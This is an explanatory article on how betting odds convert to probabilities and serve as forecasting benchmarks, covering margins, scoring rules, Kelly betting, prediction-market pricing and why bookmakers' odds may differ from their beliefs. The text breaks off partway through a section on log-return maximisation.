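# Betting odds as a benchmark forecast, and when they reveal what bookmakers believe

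## What betting odds say and what is claimed for them

Betting odds set how much a winning bet pays on an uncertain event, such as a football match, a horse race or an election. A bet on an unlikely outcome has to pay more before a sensible person will take it, so odds also contain information about probability, and journalists, economists and statisticians routinely convert them into forecasts. Researchers who build forecasting models, above all in sport, also treat the odds as the standard that a new forecast has to beat. They usually argue that anyone with a better estimate could bet on it and win money, and that whoever was losing to them would change the odds until the opportunity had gone.

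Several facts about betting weaken that argument. Bookmakers charge for their service and set prices for profit, their customers have biases, and many firms turn away customers who win. How much this matters depends on what is claimed for the odds, and stating the claims precisely takes a little arithmetic.

### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the total returned on a winning bet of 1, including the stake. At 2.10, a winning £1 bet returns £2.10, a profit of £1.10. A British betting shop would write these odds as 11/10, and an American firm would write them as +110. Dividing 1 by the decimal odds gives the inverse odds, here 0.476 or 47.6%. Whelan (2026), in *Basics of Betting Markets*, a set of lecture notes from University College Dublin, calls this the break-even win rate, because someone who takes many bets at 2.10 makes money only by winning more than 47.6% of them.

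Take a football match on which a bookmaker offers 2.10 for a home win, 3.40 for a draw and 3.80 for an away win.

| Outcome | Decimal odds | Inverse odds | Normalised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 2.10 | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Draw | 3.40 | 29.4% | 28.5% |
| Away win | 3.80 | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| Sum (before rounding) | | 103.35% | 100% |

Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The inverse odds add up to 1.0335. This sum is called the booksum, and its excess over 1, here 3.35%, is the margin. Dividing each of the inverse odds by the booksum gives the normalised probabilities in the last column.

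The hold is the share of all stakes that the bookmaker keeps when stakes are divided so that it earns the same whatever the outcome. If customers stake £1,000 on this match in the proportions of the last column, the bookmaker pays out about £968 after any result and keeps £32, a hold of 3.2%. The hold equals 1 minus 1/booksum. It is close to the margin when both are small, but a booksum of 1.10 means a margin of 10% and a hold of 9.1%. Writers on betting use these words inconsistently (Whelan's "margin" is the hold), so figures from different works may not be comparable. Elaad, Reade and Singleton (2020), in *Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market*, collected the odds of 51 online bookmakers on English football from 2010 to 2018 and found an average margin of 4.8% in the Premier League and 7.2% in League Two, three divisions lower.

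Normalising looks like mere bookkeeping, but it rests on an assumption. Whelan writes the bookmaker's price as

D = (1 − m) / p

where D is the decimal odds, p the bookmaker's estimate of the probability and m its expected profit per unit staked. An outsider sees D and wants p, and one equation cannot yield two unknowns. If m is the same for every outcome of the match, the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 supplies the missing equation, and the solution is the normalised probability. The economists Richard Thaler and William Ziemba, writing in 1988, gave the name strong efficiency to this condition, under which every possible bet on an event has the same expected return.

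Many markets violate this assumption. The most common violation is the favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes lose more per unit staked than bets on likely ones. Where it occurs, normalised probabilities are too high for longshots and too low for favourites. The hold calculated from the booksum also understates the average loss across the bets on offer, as *Estimating Expected Loss Rates in Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2025) showed using football and tennis odds. Simple normalisation remains the most common way to remove the margin, but other formulas exist. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) tested several on 90,014 football matches.

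### Who sets the price

A fixed-odds bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of each bet. The odds are therefore one firm's decision, though the firm may revise them after seeing what customers do. Revisions do not affect bets already placed.

In pool (pari-mutuel) betting, which is common at racetracks, nobody sets the odds. The operator collects the stakes, takes a cut and divides the rest among those who picked the winner. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, gives the example of a $1,000 pool with a 10% cut, which leaves $900. If bettors put $450 on the winning horse, each dollar bet on it returns $2; if they put $600 on it, each dollar returns $1.50. A horse's normalised probability is therefore its share of the money staked. Pool odds match the true chances only if bettors as a group divide their stakes in proportion to those chances.

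On an exchange, bettors trade with one another. One person backs an outcome, another lays it (bets against it), and the exchange pairs them and takes a commission. Prediction markets work the same way but quote prices differently. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 46 cents corresponds to a probability of about 46%. Exchanges tend to offer bettors better odds than bookmakers do. For England against Serbia in November 2025, Whelan (2026), in *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets*, calculated a hold of 1.6% on the Betfair exchange after commission, while bookmakers' holds on the same match ranged from 4.7% to 8.5%. Most of the difference was in the odds on the draw and on Serbia, the longshot. Average bookmaker odds on Serbia were about 10.25, compared with roughly 13.7 on the exchange after commission.

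In a point-spread bet, the forecast is in the number of points rather than the price, which hardly varies from game to game. Bookmakers often use spreads in American football and basketball, setting a handicap in points meant to make the two sides of the bet about equally likely to win. With a spread of 6.5 points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by 7 or more. Stekler (2007) notes in *Sports Forecasting*, a review of the field, that the bettor typically stakes $11 to win $10. That is a decimal price of about 1.91 on each side, so a bettor has to be right 52.4% of the time to break even.

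Bookmakers differ in ways that matter for forecasting. A sharp bookmaker has low margins, accepts large bets from winning customers and learns from their bets. According to Whelan (2026), in *Information and Market Structure*, such a firm opens with a price from its own models, accepts only small bets at first, tracks who is betting, moves the odds quickly when customers with good records bet heavily, and raises its limits as the price settles. Pinnacle, the best-known example, advertises a "winners welcome" policy. A retail bookmaker has higher margins, concentrates on brand and promotions, and limits or bans customers who win. Its odds may still be good, because retail firms often copy or buy sharp prices. Jamie Loughead, who compiled political odds for a British bookmaker at the time of the 2016 referendum on EU membership, reported that some smaller offshore firms employed no political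 specialist and took Betfair's prices, adding a profit margin.

Most claims about the accuracy of odds concern closing odds, which are the last odds offered before the event starts. They can reflect team sheets, late injuries and every bet up to that moment. A forecaster who published the evening before had less information, which partly explains any loss to the closing odds.

### Scoring a probability forecast

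A single result rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If the away side wins the match above, a forecast of 25.5% is still reasonable. Judging a forecaster requires many events and a rule for combining their results.

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is desirable, but it is a weak property. Suppose a tennis website lists the two players of each match in random order and always gives the first a 50% chance. Over a season the first-named player wins about half the matches, so the forecasts are calibrated, but they contain no information about who will win. Suppose also that every match has a stronger player who wins 80% of the time. A second site that gives the stronger player an 80% chance and the weaker player 20% is calibrated too. If a bookmaker relied on the first site and offered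 decimal odds of 2 on both players, readers of the second site could back the stronger player and get back an average of £1.60 for every £1 staked.

Scoring rules distinguish the two sites. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and the 50% site scores 0.25 while the informed site scores 0.16. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better in this form, and the 50% site averages 0.693 while the informed site averages 0.500. The log score penalizes misplaced confidence much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that occurs receives an infinite penalty.

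Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe. The algebra for the Brier score is short. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is zero only when q = p. Some plausible rules do not favor the true probability. The notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out that scoring by the absolute gap between forecast and outcome rewards people for rounding every probability to 0 or 1.

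For a football match, researchers often add up the squared gaps between forecast and result for all three outcomes, which puts the Brier score on a scale from 0 to 2. The forecast in the table scores 0.44 after a home win, 0.79 after a draw and 0.85 after an away win, while a forecast of one third for each outcome scores 0.67 whatever the result. Other researchers average over the outcomes and get numbers a third of the size. Scores on the same scale are a fair way to compare forecasters only if they forecast the same matches. Elaad and colleagues found that the mean squared error of bookmakers' inverse odds rose from 0.190 per outcome in the Premier League to 0.212 in League Two. Part of that rise may come from closer contests in the lower division, which are harder to predict.

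### How odds became the standard

In one of the first comparisons, published in 1949, the psychologist Richard Griffith grouped racehorses by their closing pool odds and checked how often each group won. The odds tracked the results closely, apart from the favourite-longshot bias. Economists later used betting to test market efficiency, since a bet, unlike a share, has a definite value on a definite date. They mostly wanted to know whether any strategy made money. According to Stekler's review, their studies also contained a great deal of evidence about forecasting, but few had assessed it as such.

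Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005), in *Odd-setters as forecasters*, compared published odds on nearly 10,000 English football matches with a statistical model that used many variables. The model did not beat the odds, and the odds improved over the five years of the sample, when growing competition probably made carelessly set odds more expensive for bookmakers. Bookmakers' odds also did better than the top entries to the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge, according to the review *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024).

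Researchers now routinely use betting odds as a benchmark forecast. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup and compared them with a reference forecast, which combined normalised closing odds from 15 to 25 bookmakers per match. The reference forecast had a Brier score of 0.498. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.497, a difference far too small to tell from one tournament which forecasts better.

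### Three claims

People who cite odds as a benchmark may be making any of three claims. The first is that odds are accurate, meaning that the probabilities derived from them match how often events happen and earn good scores. The second is that no public forecast is better. The third is that the odds, with the margin removed, equal the bookmaker's private estimate. Loughead came close to the third, writing that bookmakers price their odds to reflect probability as accurately as possible because mistakes cost them money.

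Odds can be accurate without being the best forecast available. Imagine 200 matches in which the odds put the chance of a home win at 60%. In half of them the home side's best striker is injured and the true chance is 50%; in the other half it is 70%. Home sides win about 120 of the 200, so the odds are calibrated. But a forecaster who checks the injury lists and gives 50% or 70% accordingly does better, with an expected Brier score of 0.23 against 0.24 (counting only home win or no home win). Elaad and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in real odds. The odds showed no significant bias when compared with results, yet for twelve of thirteen bookmakers, other bookmakers' odds helped predict the errors in that bookmaker's odds, explaining at most 0.1% of the variation in those errors.

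The best public forecast may differ from what the bookmaker believes. Suppose the bookmaker in the worked example privately puts the home win at 44%, but knows that local supporters will back their team at almost any odds. It shortens the home odds to 2.10, which normalises to 46.1%. If nobody else publishes a more accurate figure, those odds are the best public forecast, even though the bookmaker has a better one that it keeps private. The offshore firms that copied Betfair are a more extreme case, since they may have had no estimate of their own.

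A price can reflect what a bookmaker believes and still be a poor forecast. An odds compiler who opens a market on the next leader of a small party may post a sincere guess, with a margin added, and be badly wrong. If no one else has published a forecast of the contest, that guess is the best public forecast even though it is poor.

The claims also call for different evidence. An archive of odds and results is enough to test accuracy. Testing whether any public forecast is better requires comparing rival forecasts with the odds on the same events at the same time, or betting on the rival forecasts to see whether they make money. The bookmaker's private estimate is harder to measure. Elaad and colleagues treat it as unobserved, and connect it to the odds only by assuming that the firm adds a fixed commission to what it believes. Testing that assumption requires evidence from inside the firm,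 or a theory of what a bookmaker gains by posting different odds.

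## Theory: why informed betting should push odds toward the best estimate

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), a paper about telecommunications, includes a brief argument that bettors correct the odds. John Kelly, who worked for the telephone company AT&T, wanted to measure what an unreliable message is worth to the person who receives it. He imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire while other people are still taking bets on them. He observed that if the odds on an outcome were higher than its probability justified, a bettor could make money by backing it repeatedly, and the extra betting would bring the odds down. He was writing about pool betting, but thought the same thing probably happened in the stock market.

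How far informed bets move the odds depends on how much informed bettors stake and how large an error in the odds must be before betting on it is profitable.

### The Kelly bet

If the wire is always right and the odds are even, Kelly's gambler should bet everything on each game, doubling the money every time. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, but the first error leaves the gambler with nothing. Kelly therefore considered a gambler who bets a constant fraction of the bankroll, and asked which fraction makes it grow fastest.

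Let D be the decimal odds, p the probability of winning and x the fraction staked. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + x(D − 1), and a loss multiplies it by 1 − x. Over many bets the share of wins approaches p, so the average logarithm of these factors approaches

g(x) = p ln(1 + x(D − 1)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

This is the expected log return. Setting its derivative to zero gives the Kelly bet:

x = (pD − 1) / (D − 1)

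Gamblers sometimes call the formula "edge over odds" (Whelan, 2026, *The Kelly Criterion*). It divides the expected profit per unit staked by the profit per unit if the bet wins. If pD is 1 or less, the bettor has no edge and the best stake is zero.

Suppose a bettor knows that one side of a two-way contest has a 55% chance of winning. The table compares a bet at even odds with one at 1.909, the usual odds on an American point spread.

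| | Odds 2.00 | Odds 1.909 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse odds | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| Expected profit per unit staked | 10% | 5% |
| Kelly bet, as a share of the bankroll | 10% | 5.5% |
| Bankroll after a win | × 1.10 | × 1.05 |
| Bankroll after a loss | × 0.90 | × 0.945 |
| Expected log return per bet | 0.0050 | 0.0014 |
| Typical growth over 1,000 bets | × 150 | × 4 |

Lowering the odds from even to 1.909 halves the expected profit on each unit staked. It cuts the expected log return by almost three quarters, because the bettor also stakes less. Even after 1,000 bets, bad luck can leave this well-informed bettor with less money than at the start. The chance of this is about 6% at even odds and about 20% at 1.909.

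### Betting on every outcome

For an event with several outcomes, it is easier to analyze a bettor who spreads the whole bankroll across all of them. Let b be the list of fractions staked, q the normalised probabilities and B the booksum. The decimal odds on outcome i are then 1/(Bqᵢ), so if that outcome happens the bankroll grows by a factor of bᵢ/(Bqᵢ). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the true probabilities p gives

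expected log return = D(p‖q) − D(p‖b) − ln B

Here D(p‖q) is the relative entropy, the sum over all outcomes of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). The D does not refer to decimal odds. Relative entropy is never negative. Because ln x is at most x − 1, the sum of pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), or −D(p‖q), is at most the sum of qᵢ − pᵢ, which is zero. Relative entropy is zero only when p and q agree on every outcome.

Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, give an equivalent formula and interpret each term. The first term measures the error in the odds, the second the error in the bettor's probabilities, and the third depends only on how generous the odds are overall. A bettor who stakes in proportion to the true probabilities makes the second term zero and earns D(p‖q) − ln B.

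Bettors do not know the true probabilities, but the same algebra applies to their beliefs. If p is the list of probabilities a bettor believes, staking according to any other list b lowers the log return the bettor expects by D(p‖b). A bettor who wants the bankroll to grow as fast as possible therefore has no reason to depart from p. It follows, as Kelly noted, that when the booksum is 1 the gambler "ignores the posted odds" and divides the money according to belief.

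The formula also connects betting to the log score. D(p‖q) − D(p‖b) is the expected log score of the odds minus that of the bettor, where lower is better. A bankroll staked in full this way grows only if the bettor's log score beats that of the normalised odds by more than ln B. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the version without a margin, in which the bettor gains if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

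Being closer to the truth than the odds takes more than picking the better side. If the true chance is 55%, the odds are even, and a bettor puts the chance at 60%, the Kelly formula sets the stake at 20% of the bankroll. Each bet then has a positive expected profit, but the expected log return is −0.0001, so the bankroll would not grow in the long run. This is because 60% is about as far from the true chance as the 50% implied by the odds.

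In the earlier example of 200 matches, the odds were calibrated but did not reflect injuries to the home side's striker. With no margin, a Kelly bettor who read the injury lists would typically multiply their bankroll by about 67 over those matches. At a booksum of 1.05, with both sides' odds reduced in proportion, the factor would still be about 11. Informed betting can therefore put strong pressure on odds even when comparing them with past results would show no bias.

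With a margin, the bettor should keep some of the bankroll as cash instead of spreading all of it across the outcomes. At 1.909 on both sides, ln B is 0.0465, far more than the 0.0050 that the 55% bettor's information is worth, so a fully spread bankroll would shrink by about 4% per bet. *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions* (Long, 2026) gives the solution for any number of outcomes, which is to stake pᵢ − c/Dᵢ on outcome i whenever that is positive, where Dᵢ is the decimal odds and c is the share of the bankroll kept as cash. Cash keeps its value whatever happens, so it acts as a small bet on every outcome, and the bettor adds to it only where the odds look generous. For one bet, this reduces to the Kelly formula above. The expected log return of a single Kelly bet is the relative entropy between the bettor's probability and the inverse odds, as *The Gittins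 Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) also finds, and it falls to zero when the two are equal.

### How much error the margin allows

An informed bettor corrects the odds only when doing so pays. If no bet on an event is profitable, then pᵢDᵢ is at most 1 for every outcome, so each true probability is at most the inverse odds. That limits it from above. A lower limit follows because the probabilities add up to 1. The other outcomes together can have no more than the sum of their own inverse odds, which leaves at least the following for outcome i:

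1 − (B − 1/Dᵢ) = 1/Dᵢ − (B − 1)

Each true probability therefore lies between the inverse odds less the margin and the inverse odds.

| Decimal odds | Booksum | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Normalised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.909 on both sides | 1.048 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| 2.10 (home win) | 1.0335 | 44.3% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| 3.40 (draw) | 1.0335 | 26.1% | 29.4% | 28.5% |
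| 3.80 (away win) | 1.0335 | 23.0% | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| 34 (a longshot) | 1.05 | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |

For the likelier outcomes, these intervals are narrow enough to make the odds useful. The longshot's interval is almost useless for judging the size of its chance, which could be 2.8%, 0.5% or zero. Someone who knew that the chance was 1% could not profit from that knowledge at a bookmaker. Backing every other outcome would lose about 3% of their stakes on average, because the inverse odds on those outcomes add up to 1.021 while their combined chance is 99%. Backing the longshot would be even worse. Informed bettors will correct a longshot's odds when they are too high, but the margin can make it unprofitable to correct odds that are too low, so the favourite-longshot bias can persist.

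The width of the interval equals the margin, so it depends heavily on where people can bet. For the England–Serbia match described earlier, the width was about 1.6 percentage points on the Betfair exchange and between about 5 and 9 points at the bookmakers. A bettor who can take the best price on each outcome from many firms faces a lower booksum than at any single firm, and therefore a narrower interval.

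The limits describe what is profitable before expenses, and a bettor who has to buy data and spend time building a model will leave small errors in the odds alone. Also, "true probability" here means only the probability given the information that bettors have. If no bettor knows that a team's striker is injured, nobody will back the other side because of it.

### Prices among many bettors

So far we have considered one informed bettor facing fixed odds. In a real market, many people bet, they disagree, and their bets set the price. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) works out the price that results if they all make Kelly bets. It assumes a prediction market with no margin or commission, in which an auctioneer finds the price at which purchases match sales.

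At a price of m, someone who believes the probability is p > m stakes the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on the event. Someone who believes p < m stakes (m − p)/m against it. Write w for each bettor's share of the total wealth. Equating the number of contracts on the two sides and simplifying gives

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ

The price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, with each belief weighted by wealth. If all bettors are equally rich, the price is the unweighted average, a known result that *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates and proves.

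Two bettors, Anna and Ben, each start with half the money. Anna thinks an event has a 70% chance and Ben thinks 40%, so the price is 55%. Anna stakes 33% of her money on the event and Ben stakes 27% of his against it. If the event happens, Anna ends with 64% of the total and Ben with 36%. If they then bet on a similar event with unchanged opinions, the price will be 59%. If the first event doesn't happen, Ben ends with 67% of the total and the next price will be 50%.

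In general, a bettor's share of the wealth changes by a factor of p/m when the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) when it does not. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising the probabilities of competing hypotheses as evidence arrives. Each bettor corresponds to a hypothesis, and the bettor's share of the wealth is that hypothesis's current probability. The price can therefore improve even if nobody changes their mind. In one of their simulations, 100 bettors with equal wealth held fixed beliefs, drawn at random, about an event with a true chance of 50%. The price closely followed how often the event had happened so far, only because money moved to the bettors whose beliefs fitted the results.

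They also proved a limit on how badly such a market can do. Let L be the total log score of the price over a series of events and Lᵢ that of bettor i. Multiplying together the factors by which the bettor's wealth changed shows that the bettor ends with a share of wᵢ exp(L − Lᵢ), where wᵢ is the starting share. Nobody can hold more than all the money, so this share is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

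L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

This is a regret bound, meaning a limit on how far the price can fall behind the best bettor in hindsight. It holds for every bettor and every sequence of results, even one an adversary chose to make the price perform badly. With 100 equally wealthy bettors, each starts with 1% of the money, so the price can fall behind the best of them by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, in total. That is at most about 0.0046 per event over 1,000 events, and 0.00046 over 10,000.

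The bound of 0.0046 per event is almost as large as the penalty for quoting 50% when the true chance is 55%. A very good forecaster with very little money would take even longer to affect the odds. Someone who knows the true chance is 55%, in a market that prices it at 50%, needs about 2,800 bets to turn a millionth of the total wealth into a substantial share, and election betting does not offer that many similar events.

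The bound also compares the price only with the best single bettor, and someone who combined everyone's information might do much better. Suppose one bettor knows that a team's striker is injured and another knows that its goalkeeper is ill. A wealth-weighted average of their beliefs will be too optimistic about the team, because each has allowed for only one of the problems. The average would improve only if bettors learned from the price, which the basic version of the model rules out.

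Many real gamblers stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly bet, a practice called fractional Kelly. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) describes the assumptions behind Kelly's rule as unrealistic, but found modified versions of it widespread among bettors. Staking less protects bettors who have overestimated their edge, and in the example at even odds, half the Kelly bet still earns three quarters of the maximum expected log return. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly bet is equivalent to making a full Kelly bet on the belief λp + (1 − λ)m, a weighted average of the bettor's own estimate p and the price m. The price then becomes an average of bettors' estimates weighted by wealth times λ, so people who trust their own judgment more have more influence. Whether this makes the price more accurate depends on whether the more confident bettors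 are also better forecasters.

### Does the argument need logarithmic utility?

Maximising expected log return amounts to treating each doubling of wealth as equally valuable. Economists call this logarithmic utility, and many have objected that most people do not have it. Kelly denied that the rule depended on how the gambler valued money. He used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. His gambler will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who stakes a different constant fraction eventually, and then stay ahead.

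Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics behind Kelly betting but rejected the advice to bet that way. *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011) contains Samuelson's concession that the log maximiser will almost surely beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But a bettor may want something other than the best chance of finishing ahead. Consider ten bets at even odds with a 55% chance of winning each. Staking everything every time leads to ruin with a probability of 99.75%, and otherwise multiplies the money by 1,024. The average result is 2.6 times the starting bankroll, against 1.1 times for the Kelly bettor, so someone who cares only about average wealth should prefer to stake everything.

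In defense of Kelly betting, *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* points out that the counterexamples of Samuelson and Robert Merton depend on events whose probability shrinks toward zero over time, and that people who follow those strategies will almost surely end up worse off by their own standard. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) argues that the logarithm appears only because gains and losses multiply over time, and is not a utility function. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) lists further advantages of Kelly betting, such as the highest median wealth and the shortest time to reach a large target, but concedes that it can recommend extremely large bets.

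Bloggers have continued the dispute. *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* emphasises properties of the rule that hold whatever the bettor's utility function. The reply, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, argues that most of these are unconvincing reasons to follow the rule. For instance, maximising median wealth means ignoring how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. The reply accepts one argument that does not depend on logarithmic utility: no rival strategy can finish ahead of Kelly more than half the time.

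Samuelson seems right about what people ought to do, since no theorem about growth can determine how much risk a person should want. But the accuracy of odds depends on how bettors affect the price, and parts of the argument still hold if some bettors are not log maximisers.

The error interval does not depend on utility being logarithmic. For any smooth utility function U and wealth W, staking a small fraction x changes expected utility by approximately xWU′(W)(pD − 1). This is positive whenever pD exceeds 1, so even a cautious bettor gains from a sufficiently small bet with an edge. A risk-neutral bettor, who cares only about average profit, wants to stake as much as possible when there is an edge. If this bettor has ample funds and the odds move after each bet, they stop betting only when the edge is gone.

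The link between stakes and beliefs is weaker when bettors do not follow the Kelly rule. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and does not let him reinvest the winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. His bet reveals which outcome he thinks is most underpriced, but not by how much. If Anna and Ben were risk-neutral and staked everything they had, the price would be 50%, because half the money would be on each side. It would still be 50% if Anna thought the event 99% likely. If they were Kelly bettors, her change of belief would raise the price to about 70%.

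The most fragile part of the argument is the claim that wealth moves toward good forecasters. If Anna and Ben stake everything, one of them is bankrupt after a single event, and it may well be the better forecaster. A risk-neutral gambler with a fixed weekly stake avoids this, but the profits do not compound. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that in a mixed market, a Kelly bettor will come to dominate others whose forecasts are no better, but may also take money from better forecasters who stake badly, which could make the price worse. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* found that even where the log strategy wins, it can take a very long time to do so when the bets are risky.

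### Who has to be betting

Informed betting can improve the odds on an event only if someone with a better estimate bets on it. Even an excellent published forecast does not affect the odds unless someone acts on it. Betting by people who merely think they are informed does not help either. Whelan simulated bettors whose beliefs were the true probabilities plus a random error, typically of about two percentage points. The bookmakers knew the true probabilities and took a 4% margin. The bettors bet when their errors made the odds look generous, and they lost 8% of their wealth over 52 Kelly bets.

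Informed bettors must also be able to stake enough to make their research worthwhile. With a 55% chance of winning at odds of 1.909, the expected profit is 5% of the stake. That is £1 per bet if the limit is £20, which will not pay for much research, and £500 if the limit is £10,000. Many retail bookmakers restrict customers who win. On an exchange, the amount a bettor stakes directly affects how far the price moves. In the Kelly market, a bettor who believes 55% and has 2% of the money, among others who all believe 50%, moves the price only to 50.1%. A sharp bookmaker that recognises the customer may move its odds further.

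Informed bettors may also hold back if they know that their own bets affect the odds they receive. In pool betting, each extra pound on a horse lowers the return on the pounds already bet on it. If a pool with no deduction holds £50 on each of two horses, a lone risk-neutral bettor who knows that one of them has a 55% chance of winning maximises expected profit by adding only about £5. This moves the horse's normalised probability from 50% to 52.5%. Competition between several such bettors would push it further towards 55%.

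Where these conditions hold and margins are low, the odds should stay close to the estimate of the best-informed people who bet seriously. That supports the claim that no public forecast is better than the odds, since anyone could bet using a better one. It gives less support to the claim that odds reveal what the bookmaker believes, because a firm that starts with a poor estimate may end the day with excellent odds after its customers' bets correct them. The firm's own opinion will match those odds only if it learned from the bets.

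The bookmaker may also know more than its customers. In the earlier example, a firm offered 2.10 on a home win but privately put the chance at 44%. A bettor who shared that belief would give the draw and the away win a combined chance of 56%. Their inverse odds add up to 55.7%, so backing both would earn about 0.5% on average, and enough such betting would push the firm's odds back toward its belief. But if the best-informed customer gives the home side a 46% chance and agrees with the odds on the relative chances of the other two outcomes, that customer has no profitable bet, and the firm is not forced to reveal its 44% estimate.

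## Theory: why a profit-seeking bookmaker posts odds that differ from its own estimate

Kelly's gambler takes the odds as given and does best by staking according to belief, whereas a bookmaker sets the odds and lets its customers choose the stakes. More generous odds attract more bets but make each bet less profitable for the bookmaker, so the most profitable odds depend on how customers respond as well as on what is likely to happen. *Optimal Bookmaking* (Lorig, Zhou and Zou, 2019) analyzes a general form of this problem, in which the bookmaker can change its prices at any moment and the prices affect how fast bets arrive. The case of a single price can be solved with a few lines of algebra.

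### Pricing for customers who disagree

Suppose a bookmaker believes that an outcome has probability p and offers decimal odds D on it. If customers stake an amount B(D) at those odds, the expected profit before running costs is

(1 − pD) B(D)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

D = (1/p) × ε/(1 + ε)

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which stakes rise when the odds rise by 1%. The bookmaker starts from the break-even odds, 1/p, and marks them down, by less if its customers are sensitive to price. Montone (2015), in *Optimal Pricing in the Online Betting Market*, derived this rule but applied one markdown to every outcome of an event, on the ground that informed traders would exploit a firm that adjusted its odds to its customers' biases. Normalising would then recover p. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, let the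 bookmaker choose a separate markdown for each outcome, and normalising no longer works.

Their customers disagree about the chances. Each one stakes the same amount on an outcome if the odds look profitable, which means that the customer's own probability is at least 1/D. Suppose these probabilities are spread evenly up to p + a, so that the keenest optimist overestimates the chance by a. The number of people who bet is then proportional to p + a − 1/D, and expected profit is proportional to

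(1 − pD)(p + a − 1/D) = 2p + a − p(p + a)D − 1/D

The derivative is zero when 1/D² = p(p + a), so the most profitable odds are

D = 1/√(p(p + a))

Whelan (2026) points out in *Monopoly and Oligopoly* that these odds are the geometric mean of the break-even odds and the worst odds the most optimistic bettor would accept. Pessimists' beliefs do not appear in the formula because pessimists will not bet at any odds the firm would offer.

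Suppose the favourite in a two-team match has a 70% chance of winning, and the bookmaker knows this. Customers' estimates are spread evenly from 60% to 80%, so they are right on average.

| | Favourite | Longshot |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker's estimate | 70% | 30% |
| Keenest optimist's estimate | 80% | 40% |
| Break-even odds | 1.429 | 3.333 |
| Worst odds the keenest optimist accepts | 1.250 | 2.500 |
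| Most profitable odds | 1.336 | 2.887 |
| Inverse odds | 74.8% | 34.6% |
| Normalised probability | 68.4% | 31.6% |
| Bettors' average loss | 6.5% | 13.4% |

The booksum is about 1.095, and normalising the odds gives the favourite a 68.4% chance, although the bookmaker believes it is 70%. Bets on the longshot lose twice as much per unit staked, on average, as bets on the favourite, so the odds show a favourite-longshot bias even though the public has no bias.

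The bookmaker charges the longshot's supporters more because they are less sensitive to price. An error of ten percentage points is proportionally larger when the chance is small, so the favourite's most optimistic supporter overestimates its chance by a seventh, and the longshot's by a third. At break-even odds, half the customers would back each side. Hegarty and Whelan calculate that if the bookmaker cut both odds by 10%, only 11% would still back the favourite, but 33% would still back the longshot.

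Posting odds in proportion to the true chances would reduce the bookmaker's profit. If these customers stake £100,000 between them, the odds in the table earn an expected £5,258, whereas proportional odds would earn an expected £4,555 at most, or 13% less. Informed bettors will not force the bookmaker to change its odds, because someone who knows that the favourite has a 70% chance expects to lose on either bet.

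An outsider also cannot infer the bookmaker's estimate from the odds without knowing what its customers believe. A bookmaker that gave the favourite a 68% chance would post the same odds if its customers' estimates ranged from 62.5% to 82.4%. Those customers tend to rate the favourite's chances higher than the bookmaker does, and the economist Steven Levitt argued in 2004 that bookmakers exploit such leanings.

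Hegarty and Whelan argue that customers keep disagreeing despite seeing the odds because the people who bet are those who still think they know better. Anyone who accepted the odds as a guide to the true chances would expect every bet to lose money and would not bet, and most people do not.

Few bookmakers are monopolists, but a firm has some power over its prices whenever customers are slow to go elsewhere. Whelan's *The Economics of How Bookmakers Set Odds* cites surveys in which the typical American sports bettor has two accounts and only 31% of bettors look for the best odds.

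### Maximising log return does not restore truthful odds

A bookmaker could try to maximise expected log return, as Kelly's gambler does. This makes little difference when the stakes are small next to its capital. If W is the capital and π the profit on a match, the expected log return is approximately

E(π)/W − E(π²)/(2W²)

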